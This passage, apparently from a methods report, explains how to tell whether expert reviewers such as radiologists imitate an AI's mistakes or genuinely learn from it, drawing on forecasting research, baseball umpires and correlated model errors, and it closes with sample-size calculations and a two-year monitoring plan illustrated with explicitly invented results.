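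The simplest protection is to measure agreement before anyone has seen the AI's answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this for forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same questions and calculated how far the models and the human forecasters overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each of five subjects. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the correlation between the human and model overestimates across subjects was 0.87. On technology questions, people overestimated by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9.

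Those forecasters could not have picked up the pattern from ChatGPT. Spiro argues that the models inherited human biases from their training text. The evidence is thin, though, because a correlation across five subjects depends heavily on each one. Excluding technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, lowers the correlation to about 0.55. For questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

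Shared training can explain a rise in agreement with the AI only if the training changes. This usually happens through new staff. Suppose graduates of a new radiology course agree with the AI on 80% of cases and graduates of the old course on 72%. If the new graduates grow from 30% of a department to 60%, average agreement rises from 74.4% to 76.8%, although no individual's judgments have changed. Following the same people over time removes this effect.

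Comparing schools and cohorts also helps explain why the same reviewers' judgments change over time. For example, some reviewers may have taken an old training course and others a new one. If reviewers exposed to the AI move 5 points toward it whichever course they took, and reviewers never exposed to it don't move, the courses are unlikely to explain the change. If graduates of the new course move and graduates of the old one don't, whether or not they use the AI, training is the better explanation.

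A difference between schools does not prove that the schools caused it. Shalizi and Thomas showed that simple imitation can create a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the two have no natural connection. For example, if most graduates of one school went to work at the hospital that adopted the AI first, the AI's influence would look like an effect of the school. It is more useful to compare graduates of the same school who work at hospitals with and without the AI.

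An organisation should also find out whether the developers trained the model on labels from the organisation's own experts. If they did, the model may have learned those reviewers' habits, including some of their mistakes. The developers' records should show whose labels they used. If reviewers who supplied labels agree with the model on 84% of cases before exposure to it, and comparable colleagues agree on 76%, the 8-point gap suggests that the model learned to judge cases as the first group does.

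This resemblance makes errors harder to interpret. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes on the case bank, and 60 of them repeat mistakes that the labellers used to make. A reviewer who makes one of those 60 may be following an old departmental habit. A reviewer who makes one of the other 40 gives better evidence that the mistake came from the model.

### Common evidence

Two people can change their minds in the same way because they both read the same new study. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* calls the equivalent problem in social networks environmental confounding, which arises because connected people also tend to share an environment that affects them all. For expert reviewers, that environment includes guidelines, published findings, conference talks and instructions from management.

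New evidence usually has a date and applies to particular cases. An organisation can use the log of changes described earlier to mark which cases in its bank each guideline or finding affects, then compare trends in the affected and unaffected cases. For example, if a professional body publishes new advice on lung nodules between two test sessions, and nodules make up 30% of the case bank, the organisation can compare the trend in those cases with the trend in the other 70%.

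| Change in unaided agreement with the reference model | Nodule cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reviewers | +14 points | +4 points | +7 points |
| Never-exposed reviewers | +10 points | 0 | +3 points |
| Difference | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The never-exposed reviewers moved only on nodules, which is what the new advice would produce. The exposed reviewers moved a further 4 points on both kinds of case, which the advice does not explain. Without a never-exposed group, an organisation would have only the first row. It could still tell that the 4-point rise on other cases had nothing to do with the nodule advice, but not how much of the 14-point rise on nodules came from the AI.

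A fixed reference model cannot learn from a guideline published after its training. If the guideline changes the right answer, reviewers who follow it will move away from the model, which can hide real influence on other cases. Learning moves reviewers toward a fixed model only when the model already reflects what they learn. An organisation should therefore check each item in its log against the model's training date, and have its independent experts review the correct answers when a guideline changes them.

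Spiro's study also tested for common evidence. He found 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the last forecast of the whole community before 1 November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But both people and models could have been moving toward the truth, so he fitted

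change in forecast = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The estimate for b₁ was 0.061 and the estimate for b₂ was 0.023. Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance, the models gave it 60%, and it happened. The pull of the truth would account for 0.061 × 60 = 3.7 percentage points of movement, and the pull of the models for 0.023 × 20 = 0.5 points. The second effect was not statistically significant.

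The data are too weak to support Spiro's conclusion that movement toward the truth fully explains the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the confidence interval for b₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073. At the upper end, the models would have moved the forecast in the example by 1.5 points. ChatGPT had been public for only about two months at the start of the later period, and the community forecast is a median, which may not move if only a minority of people copy an AI.

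A significant result would have been hard to interpret as well, because the eventual outcome is an imperfect record of what people knew at the time. News in January 2023 may have made an event that never happened look likely. Forecasters would have raised their estimates, and a model trained on the same news might also give a high estimate. The equation would then attribute the forecasters' increase to the models. Spiro also ran the models in 2025, when some of them had probably seen the answers in training. A workplace study can avoid these problems by recording the AI's answers at the start and logging new evidence as it appears.

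### Comparison models

Shared training, new guidelines and practice should bring reviewers closer to any accurate model, while imitation should bring them closer to the one they use. An organisation can therefore compare the same unaided judgments with the output of its own AI and with that of a model the reviewers have never used. If agreement rises by 8 points with its own AI and 2 points with the other model, most of the change is specific to the AI in use, which suggests that the AI influenced the reviewers.

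The test gets weaker the more alike the two models are. Suppose the organisation's AI gets 100 yes/no cases wrong. At the start, reviewers make the same mistake on 20 of them. After a year of imitating the AI, they make it on 40, and the new mistakes are spread evenly. The table shows how their agreement with each model changes on these 100 cases.

| AI's 100 mistakes that the comparison model also makes | Change in agreement with the AI | Change in agreement with the comparison model | Difference | Distinctive errors left to study |
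|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +20 | −12 | 32 | 80 |
| 60 | +20 | +4 | 16 | 40 |
| 90 | +20 | +16 | 4 | 10 |

In every row, reviewers have picked up the same amount from the AI. But when the comparison model shares 90 of the AI's mistakes, reviewers seem to have moved almost as far toward that model, even though they have never seen it. Counting only distinctive errors gives the right answer in all three rows, since reviewers repeat 20% of them at the start and 40% later. In the last row, however, this is a rise from two cases to four, which is far too few to rely on.

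Real models are often at least this similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so in 60% of such cases, compared with the 33% expected if each model chose a wrong option at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

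Choosing a comparison model from a different company reduces shared errors only slightly. On the first set, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, which is a problem because a comparison model has to be about as accurate as the AI under study. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. They report that it is stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and that using a model with an unusual architecture may not avoid it.

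The average correlation of 0.77 that Spiro reports between his three models' forecasting errors overstates their similarity. He concludes from it that the models behave almost like a single forecaster, but he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have identical errors and a correlation of 1, whatever their reasons. Part of the 0.77 comes from events that were hard to predict.

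The organisation should therefore choose its comparison model by running several candidates on the case bank at the start and counting how many of the AI's mistakes each one shares. A model built differently, such as an older image classifier, may be worth including even if it is somewhat less accurate. Reviewers will agree with it less often, but the study uses only the change in their agreement over time.

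A stronger version of the test uses two sites with different AI systems. For example, radiologists at a hospital that uses model A and radiologists at one that uses model B could all take test sessions that include cases where each model makes distinctive errors.

| Change in agreement on distinctive errors | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that uses model A | +12 points | +2 points |
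| Hospital that uses model B | +2 points | +12 points |

A new guideline or a general loss of skill would not produce this pattern, because either one would have to push the two hospitals in opposite directions. Local practice is the remaining explanation to rule out. If each supplier tuned its model on its customer's records, each hospital's radiologists might be moving toward a local habit that the model already reflects. In that case, colleagues at the same hospital who were never exposed to the model would move the same way.

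### Genuine learning

People can learn from an AI and retain what they learned when they work without it. In randomised studies of lung CT diagnosis, AI input during practice raised later unaided accuracy by 9.9 percentage points. A field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students varied AI use in training and in the diagnostic task separately, to separate the benefit of learning with AI from the benefit of having its help during diagnosis. Each improved the students' performance on its own, and students who had both were the most accurate.

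Gains like these will normally appear as drift because people who become more accurate also tend to agree more often with an accurate AI. Someone who tracked only agreement might recommend less contact with the AI, even if that contact had made the students better at both diagnosis and oversight.

The control group allows such a study to attribute improvement to the AI, since students who practise without it also improve. Researchers would also need the AI's answers to the test cases to know how the students improved. Students could gain 9.9 points on average and still have learned to make the AI's mistakes on a few types of case, as happened in the bias-inheritance experiments described earlier. Medical students have more to learn than radiologists with 20 years of experience, so the gain may be smaller for experts.

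Learning and imitation can happen in the same person. For example, a reviewer might judge 1,000 yes/no cases, 900 of which the AI gets right.

| | Before exposure | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the AI is right | 720 of 900 | 774 of 900 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Total correct | 800 | 844 |
| Agreement with the AI | 740 | 804 |

The reviewer's accuracy has risen by 4.4 percentage points, so the reviewer has become better at the job as most people would define it. But the same reviewer has become worse at checking the AI, and now lets 30 of its mistakes through instead of 20. Which change matters more depends on whether the organisation employs the reviewer to make decisions or to catch the AI's errors.

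One way to examine what a reviewer has learned is to test them on exceptions to a rule the AI uses. If the AI relies on a certain shadow to detect disease, the case bank can include scans in which the shadow has a harmless cause that is visible elsewhere in the image. A reviewer who understands why the shadow matters should recognise the exception, while one who has only learned that the AI tends to report disease when the shadow appears will probably get the case wrong. This test requires knowing what the AI relies on, which is often unclear for large models.

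### Baseball umpires

The longest record of experts whose unaided judgments moved toward a machine's comes from baseball. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over the plate, and a ball if it did not. A strike helps the pitcher. Umpires in Major League Baseball (MLB) made these calls without technical help until 2026, and tracking systems graded the calls afterwards. These systems measure where a pitch went and are not AI models that learn from examples, but their feedback worked in much the same way as exposure to an AI's answers.

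*Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017) reports that in 2001 the league began to install a camera system called QuesTec, which later covered 13 ballparks, and sent umpires a disc with the location of every pitch and their calls. Some umpires ignored the discs, and one said he threw them straight in the trash. A better system, PITCHf/x, had reached every major-league park by 2008, and from 2009 umpires could read a detailed report online after each game.

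Umpires' calls then moved steadily toward the system's. Post, Tang and Zimmerman (2025), in *On the evolution of the accuracy, within-game consistency, and geometry*, found that the share of correct calls rose from less than 86% in 2008 to almost 92% in 2023. By the end of that period, the zone umpires called matched the official one except that it was still about 10% too large.

Some biases did not follow. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires between 2008 and 2015. They described each umpire with a model that gives the chance of a strike call:

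P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − α)))

Here d is the pitch's distance from the centre of the umpire's zone, α is the distance at which the chance of a strike call is 50%, and β is how sharply the calls change at that point. An umpire with a β of 8.5 would call a strike 30% of the time on a pitch 1.2 inches beyond the side edge of the zone, compared with 22% for a β of 12.5.

Umpires' consistency, β, improved by about a third over the period. But they called a zone roughly 0.2 inches larger when the home team was pitching, and this bias did not change. Most biases that depended on the count of balls and strikes also persisted, although a few shrank. A tracking system's calls do not depend on which team is pitching, so umpires who had fully adopted its judgments would have lost the home-team bias. They had learned to see pitches more precisely without changing how the situation affected their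 decisions. A drift study should likewise break down its results by type of case, since overall agreement can rise while particular biases stay the same.

Baseball also shows how hard it is to find a comparison group that the technology has not influenced. PITCHf/x was not installed in the minor leagues, where future major-league umpires work, but those leagues might have passed on instructions based on its data. Flannagan and colleagues therefore left 35 umpires who debuted after 2008 out of one analysis. Instructions alone may be enough to change umpires' calls. In 2001, the league told umpires to call more strikes, and the strike rate suddenly rose, although umpires had received no feedback on individual pitches. New reviewers may similarly have learned from teachers or guidelines that an AI had already influenced.

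Among the 86 umpires who remained, the younger ones improved faster. The model predicts that over ten years a 30-year-old would become 47% more consistent and a 60-year-old 25%, if both started at the same level. The team could not tell whether younger umpires learn faster or older ones have more old habits to unlearn. Younger professional Go players also gained more from engines, so faster drift among young reviewers is weak evidence about what causes the drift.

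Umpires seem to have responded to how the league scored them as well as to what the machine measured. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that the league narrowed the margin of error it allowed umpires in 2025. Their accuracy reached a record 92.83%, but they got there by calling more balls. Because 68% of their calls are on pitches outside the zone, this raised their overall score even though their accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. If an organisation pays or promotes reviewers according to their agreement with an AI, it should expect them to move toward it for that reason alone.

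None of this evidence can separate agreement from accuracy, because a call counts as correct if it matches the tracking system. The rise from 86% to 92% is therefore a rise in both. This scoring also means that the system has no recorded mistakes, so error agreement, which counts how often people repeat a machine's mistakes, cannot be calculated. As a result, two of the five columns in the table of predictions are identical and another is empty.

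The system made mistakes, however. Mills reports that PITCHf/x located a pitch to within about half an inch. Operators also drew the top and bottom of the zone by hand, and in 2007 data the height of Derek Jeter's zone varied by as much as nine inches between games. An umpire who learned to match the system's errors would have looked more accurate. If a second, more precise instrument had measured the same pitches, researchers could check for this by looking at calls on the pitches that PITCHf/x put in the wrong place.

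Even with perfect measurements, an umpire's accuracy depends on how the strike zone is defined. The rulebook sets the top at the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and the bottom just below the kneecap. The automated system that MLB introduced in 2026 uses fixed shares of the player's height instead. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* lists these as 53.5% for the top and 27% for the bottom, so the zone for a player six feet tall runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The automated system also checks the ball's position at the middle of the plate, so a pitch that dips into the zone only at the back of the plate is a strike under the rulebook but not under the automated system. An umpire who learns to call that pitch a ball becomes more accurate by the automated system's standard but less accurate by the rulebook's.

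Under the 2026 rules, the umpire still calls the pitch first, and players can then challenge the call. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports how often the system overturned challenged calls in its first season. Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate. Comparing radiologists with an AI only on disputed cases would create the same problem. The unchallenged calls could still be useful for research, since umpires make every call before the system's result is available.

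### When learning from an AI is also influence

In most expert work, the right answer eventually becomes known for some cases but not others. When a biopsy or a later outcome establishes it, researchers can measure whether exposure to the AI made reviewers more accurate and whether they now repeat more of its mistakes. For cases where experts disagree about the right answer, researchers can show only that exposure changed reviewers' conclusions.

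AI influence, as defined earlier, includes changes for better or worse, so it can include genuine learning. No comparison group can therefore divide the effect into influence and learning. We can tell whether the change was an improvement only by comparing reviewers' judgments with the truth about the cases.

Suppose a randomised study finds that exposure changed reviewers' verdicts on 10 of every 100 disputed yes/no cases, always toward the AI. If q is the share of those changed verdicts on which the AI is right, then

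change in correct verdicts per 100 cases = 10 × (2q − 1)

Reviewers gained 10 correct verdicts if the AI is right in all 10 cases, and lost 10 if it is wrong in all of them. Outside experts might put q, the share of these cases where the AI is right, between 0.4 and 0.7, which would narrow the range to between a net loss of 2 correct verdicts and a net gain of 4. Adding reviewers would make the estimate of 10 more precise, but it would not show whether reviewers learned from the AI or were misled by it.

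More information about q has to come from outside the study. Some disputes are settled when a patient's disease progresses or a company defaults, so the original verdicts are worth keeping and scoring again a year or two later. The cases that resolve may not be typical, because doctors investigate some patients more thoroughly than others. Some questions, such as whether a manuscript is important enough to publish, may never have an outcome that everyone accepts.

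The standard can also move toward the AI if the experts who set it use the same system. Baseball made such a change openly, by writing the machine's version of the strike zone into its challenge system. In medicine or peer review, the standard could shift without anyone deciding to change it. An organisation can detect this by keeping the correct answers that independent experts gave at the start and later asking a new panel to judge a sample of the same cases. It can then check whether the answers that changed moved toward the AI's.

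## Sample sizes and a worked two-year monitoring plan

The size of a drift study depends mainly on how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers judge. If an AI is right on 90% of cases, a rise in error agreement from 20% to 30% moves raw agreement by only one percentage point, for example from 74% to 75%. Detecting that change would take about 30,000 judgments in each wave, or round of test sessions. If the study measures agreement only on the AI's mistakes, the change is ten points, and detecting it takes about 290 judgments per wave.

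### How many of the AI's mistakes reviewers must judge

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of independent judgments needed in each wave:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the error agreement before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

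Judgments by one reviewer are not independent, because some people fall for the AI's kind of mistake more often than others. To allow for this, multiply n by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of AI mistakes each reviewer judges per wave and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. With 15 mistakes each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.7. The study then needs about 490 judgments per wave, or 33 reviewers. The correlation matters a great deal. At 0.01 the study would need 23 reviewers, and at 0.10 it would need 47.

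A never-exposed group roughly doubles the requirement in each group and wave, because the estimate is now a difference between two uncertain changes.

| AI mistakes each reviewer judges per wave | Reviewers needed, exposed group only | Reviewers needed in each group, with a never-exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 130 |
| 15 | 33 | 62 |
| 30 | 24 | 45 |
| 60 | 20 | 36 |

These figures are somewhat conservative because they are based on having different reviewers in each wave. When the same reviewers return, stable differences between them cancel out, leaving only differences in how much they change.

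Few existing trials come close to these numbers. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people making 28 decisions each, and a 90%-accurate AI would be wrong on only about three of those 28.

### Oversampling the AI's mistakes

A reviewer would have to judge about 150 randomly drawn cases to see 15 mistakes by a 90%-accurate AI. At the rates paid in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, that would cost $1,125 to $1,950 per reviewer. A cheaper method is to run the AI on a large pool of cases with known answers, then draw its mistakes and correct answers separately. A session with 15 mistakes and 45 correct answers needs only 60 cases. Medical studies often enrich their samples similarly. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* describes a study in which half of the 500 cases were cancers, partly to reduce the burden on its 17 readers.

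Oversampling distorts any index that covers all cases, so the analyst has to restore the natural proportions:

raw agreement = 0.9 × agreement where the AI is right + 0.1 × agreement where it is wrong

If these two rates are 80% and 20%, the result is 74%. Without the weights, the 60-case session would give 65%.

Weights cannot correct the change in behaviour that can occur when disease is much more common in a test than in the clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, they missed 12% of the cancers. Their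 false alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though this could be due to chance. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but experiments that vary only how common targets are show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which misses rose from 7% to 16% to 30% as targets fell from 50% to 10% to 1% of images.

Expectations alone can change how carefully people look. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses two studies in which 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told to expect 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when told to expect 22.

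An enriched session will therefore tend to understate how often reviewers repeat the AI's misses at work and overstate how often they repeat its false alarms. Misses and false alarms need separate results, and every session needs the same proportions of AI misses, AI false alarms and diseased cases.

Oversampling also magnifies errors in the answer key. Suppose the AI answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases correctly, and the key is wrong on 2% of the cases the AI gets right and 2% of those it gets wrong. Scored against this key, 18 correct answers and 98 real mistakes would count as AI mistakes. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would seem to share 29% of these 116 apparent mistakes, when the true figure is 20%. Independent experts should recheck every apparent mistake before it enters the case bank, along with a sample of the AI's apparently correct answers.

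### Allowing for both reviewers and cases

Just as some reviewers copy the AI more than others, some of its mistakes are more tempting than others. A *mixed model* allows for both. For a study with an exposed and a never-exposed group, a simple version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × exposed + b₂ × later + b₃ × exposed × later + reviewer + case

where p is the chance that a reviewer gives the AI's wrong answer. "Exposed" is 1 for people in the exposed group and 0 for the others, and "later" is 1 for the final wave and 0 for the first. The reviewer and case terms raise or lower the chance for each person and each case, and the software estimates how widely these adjustments vary. The AI's influence is b₃. If never-exposed reviewers stay at 20% and exposed reviewers go from 20% to 30%, b₃ is about 0.54.

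Reviewers and cases can also differ in how much they change between waves. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to include such differences and provide code for three statistics packages. Adapted to this model, the version for the R language is:

`glmer(match ~ exposed * later + (later | reviewer) + (later | case), family = binomial)`

If an analysis leaves out the case terms, its false-positive rate climbs toward 100% as the study adds participants, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019). More participants make the average for these particular cases very precise, and the analysis wrongly treats it as a precise estimate for cases in general.

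For the same reason, a large panel cannot make up for a small case bank. Suppose the share of reviewers who would repeat a given AI mistake varies between mistakes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each wave uses 15 new mistakes. Differences in difficulty alone then give the measured change a standard error of √(2 × 15² / 15) = 5.5 points. Even with a thousand reviewers, the study would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a real 10-point rise. With 60 new mistakes per wave, the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

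Too few reviewers cause a similar problem. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many cases a study comparing two kinds of heart-vessel scan would need. To reach 80% power, six radiologists would need 170 cases and five would need 213, but three could not reach it even with 2,000.

Using the same cases in both waves improves precision because a case with a tempting mistake is as hard in the second wave as in the first, so its difficulty cancels out when the waves are compared. The remaining variation is in how much the result for each case changes. If that has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error from 15 cases is √(5² / 15) = 1.3 points. The rotating blocks described earlier repeat cases across waves without showing anyone the same case twice. Having the same person judge a case twice can improve precision further,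 provided they do not remember it. If the two verdicts correlate at 0.5, about 147 pairs of judgments give the same precision as 290 independent judgments in each wave.

Rotation also lets a study cover more of a large item bank without giving each reviewer more items. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants each respond to 15 items. The study covers 15 items if everyone gets the same set, but 45 if three groups of ten each get a different set.

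The formulas above are good enough for a first estimate, but the final sample size should come from simulation, using estimates from a pilot or the first wave. For example, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed model to data from 57 people, replaced the estimated effects with the effects the researchers wanted to be able to detect, and simulated studies of 100 to 500 people. Power passed 80% at 300 people.

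### What "no significant drift" can mean

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that nothing changed or that the study was too small to detect a change, and the confidence interval shows which. In the pilot data that Hillis and Schartz used, five radiologists were 0.044 more accurate with one kind of scan than with another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the difference was not significant. But anyone who considered a difference of 0.08 important could not have ruled it out.

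To claim that there is no important drift, an organisation has to say in advance how much would be important. This limit is the *equivalence margin*. Because only a rise in error agreement threatens oversight, the upper end of the interval has to fall below the margin. The choice should depend on consequences. If an AI makes 1,000 mistakes a year, each 10-point rise means that reviewers working alone would miss 100 more of them. With a margin of 10 points, the possible conclusions are:

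| 95% interval for AI influence on error agreement | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 12 to 22 points | The influence exceeds the margin |
| 5 to 19 points | There is an influence, and it may exceed the margin |
| 1 to 8 points | There is an influence, but it is below the margin |
| −6 to 7 points | Any influence is below the margin |
| −4 to 16 points | The study cannot tell |

The last two rows are both "not significant", but only the first of them is reassuring.

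Narrower margins require more reviewers. If exposure has no effect and each reviewer judges 30 AI mistakes per wave, a study needs 42 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point rise, and 165 per group for a 5-point rise. If exposure adds 3 points, ruling out a 10-point rise takes 86 per group. An organisation has to write down its margin before seeing the interval, because afterwards it can always find one that fits.

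### A two-year plan for 100 reviewers

The following plan is for a hospital network that is about to introduce an AI for reading chest X-rays and has 100 radiologists willing to take part. With 30 AI mistakes per session, the study needs 45 radiologists in each group. Starting with 50 in each allows for five dropouts per group.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The network runs the AI and a comparison model on about 1,200 cases with independently established answers, and registers its analysis |
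| Month 0 | All 100 radiologists take the first session. The network then randomly assigns 50 of them to start using the AI |
| Months 6 and 12 | Both groups take the second and third sessions |
| Month 24 | Both groups take the fourth session, and the network carries out the main analysis |
| After the analysis | The never-exposed group receives the AI, unless the results argue against it |

*Case mix.* The 1,200 cases should contain about 120 AI mistakes, enough for four blocks with 30 mistakes each. Each block of 90 cases has 15 in which the AI missed disease, 15 false alarms and 60 that the AI got right. Of those 60, 15 show disease, so a third of the cases in each block show disease. The groups rotate through the blocks. Every session also includes the same ten extra cases as a consistency check, which are left out of the main analysis. That makes 100 cases per session, and radiologists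 in the study by Evans and her colleagues read that many in about three hours. At the chest X-ray experiment's rates, the 400 sessions would cost $300,000 to $520,000.

The main index is error agreement. The other four are error agreement on the AI's distinctive errors, the error rate where the AI is right, accuracy, and raw agreement. The network uses only the main index at month 24 to judge whether drift has occurred. If it tested all five indices at three later sessions and treated any significant result as drift, it would have up to a 54% chance of a false alarm, assuming the tests were independent.

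The plan fixes the analysis in advance by registering the mixed model, the rule for excluding suspect judgments, the treatment of people who leave, and the 10-point margin. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment planned this way. Before registering it, the researchers chose 0.30 standard deviations as the smallest effect they cared about and calculated that they needed 695 participants across five groups.

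The network will act at month 24 if the whole interval for AI influence is above zero and the estimate is at least 10 points. If the interval includes both zero and 10, the network will extend the study. As an emergency limit, it will immediately reduce exposed radiologists' use of the AI if they repeat 35% or more of the AI's mistakes in any session, whatever the cause.

The emergency limit should be stricter than the level the network considers dangerous, because remedies take time. In an example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), skill declines by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help. In that case, an organisation would have to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs.

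### Invented results and a verdict

All results in this example are invented. Five radiologists left each group, and the remaining 45 in each completed all four sessions. The accuracy and raw agreement figures in the table are adjusted to reflect the natural proportions of AI mistakes.

| Measure | Exposed, month 0 | Exposed, month 24 | Never exposed, month 0 | Never exposed, month 24 | Difference between the changes |
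|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 20% | 33% | 20% | 21% | +12 points |
| On the AI's distinctive errors | 18% | 36% | 18% | 18% | +18 points |
| On mistakes both models make | 22% | 30% | 22% | 24% | +6 points |
| Error rate where the AI is right | 20% | 17% | 20% | 18% | −1 point |
| Accuracy | 80% | 81.4% | 80% | 81.7% | −0.3 points |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 78.0% | 74% | 75.9% | +2.1 points |

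Each group supplied 45 × 30 = 1,350 judgments of AI mistakes per session. The four values of p(1 − p) for error agreement sum to 0.707, and the design effect is 2.45, so the standard error is √(2.45 × 0.707 / 1,350), or 3.6 points. The 95% interval for AI influence is 12 ± 7, or 5 to 19 points. The mixed model would probably give a slightly narrower interval, since the same radiologists took every session.

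The interval is above zero and the estimate is above 10 points, so the network has to act. The network cannot conclude that the true influence exceeds 10 points, because the interval extends down to 5.

The other rows suggest that the exposed group was imitating the AI. Its error rate fell where the AI was right, which is evidence against a general loss of skill. The rise in errors was three times as large on the AI's distinctive mistakes as on those the comparison model shared. Half of the AI's mistakes in each block were distinctive, and the interval for the rise on those is 10 to 26 points. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this pattern, because both groups improved by almost the same amount.

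If the AI makes 1,000 mistakes a year, exposed radiologists working alone would now catch 670 of them and never-exposed ones 790. The network therefore delays giving the AI to the never-exposed group. It could also require regular practice without AI, much as regulators in other fields require people to keep up their skills. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming normal duty. Nobody knows how much unaided practice would reverse imitation, so the network should assign it to a random half of the exposed radiologists and test everyone again six months later.

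### A panel of ten

A department with ten reviewers is too small for this study. If it put five in each group and one exposed reviewer's error agreement rose by 50 points for personal reasons, the group's average would rise by 10. The department would do better to keep all ten in one group and have each judge 60 AI mistakes before the AI arrives and another 60 two years later. Five reviewers start with one half of a bank of 120 mistakes, five start with the other half, and they swap for the second wave.

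The analysis can then treat the reviewers as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to these ten people. Hillis and Schartz recommend this approach for panels of fewer than four, and it also suits a department that only wants to know about its own staff. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the 95% interval would be about ±5 points. To draw conclusions about similar reviewers elsewhere, the department would have to allow for differences between people, which would widen the interval to at least ±10 points.

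Studies with too few observations are also more likely to overestimate an effect or get its direction wrong, as *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) notes. With an interval of ±10 points, a measured rise would have to exceed 10 points to be significant. If the true rise were 5 points, any significant rise would therefore be more than twice the true size.

The ten-person study can show whether this panel now repeats more of the AI's mistakes. Without a group never exposed to the AI, it cannot establish that the AI was the cause, although a comparison model can make some other explanations less likely. The study also cannot show whether junior reviewers drift faster than senior ones, or whether any one person has drifted, since an individual's change would have an interval of about ±15 points. Several departments could answer some of these questions by using the same case bank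 and pooling their results, especially if they introduce the AI at different times.

### Signs that a result is an artefact

Before acting on a rise in error agreement, or concluding that there was none, an organisation should check whether anything other than the reviewers' judgment changed.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms move in opposite directions | Reviewers have become more or less willing to report a fault |
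| Both groups jump in the same session | New instructions, pay, software or case mix |
| The change comes from one block of cases or one or two people | Unusual cases, errors in the answer key or one reviewer's circumstances |
| The change appears only with the current version of the AI | The model changed |
| Agreement is much higher in unsupervised sessions | Hidden AI use |
| The change shrinks when the analysis includes only people who took every session | Dropout |
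| The rise began before exposure | An earlier trend or another event |
| Time per case changes sharply | A change in effort or fatigue |
| Related measures do not move | Chance, or a change specific to one index |

A shift in willingness to report faults can look like a large change in skill. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, people who raise false alarms on 5% of sound items detect 21.5% of errors. If the same people raise false alarms on 20% of sound items, they detect 50.6% of errors, although they are no better at telling sound items from faulty ones. A study that tracked only the AI's misses would record this as a large fall in error agreement.

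Critics of the Polish colonoscopy study pointed to the last sign. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they objected that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But those measures may have been too imprecise to show a fall, so their intervals need the same scrutiny as the main result.
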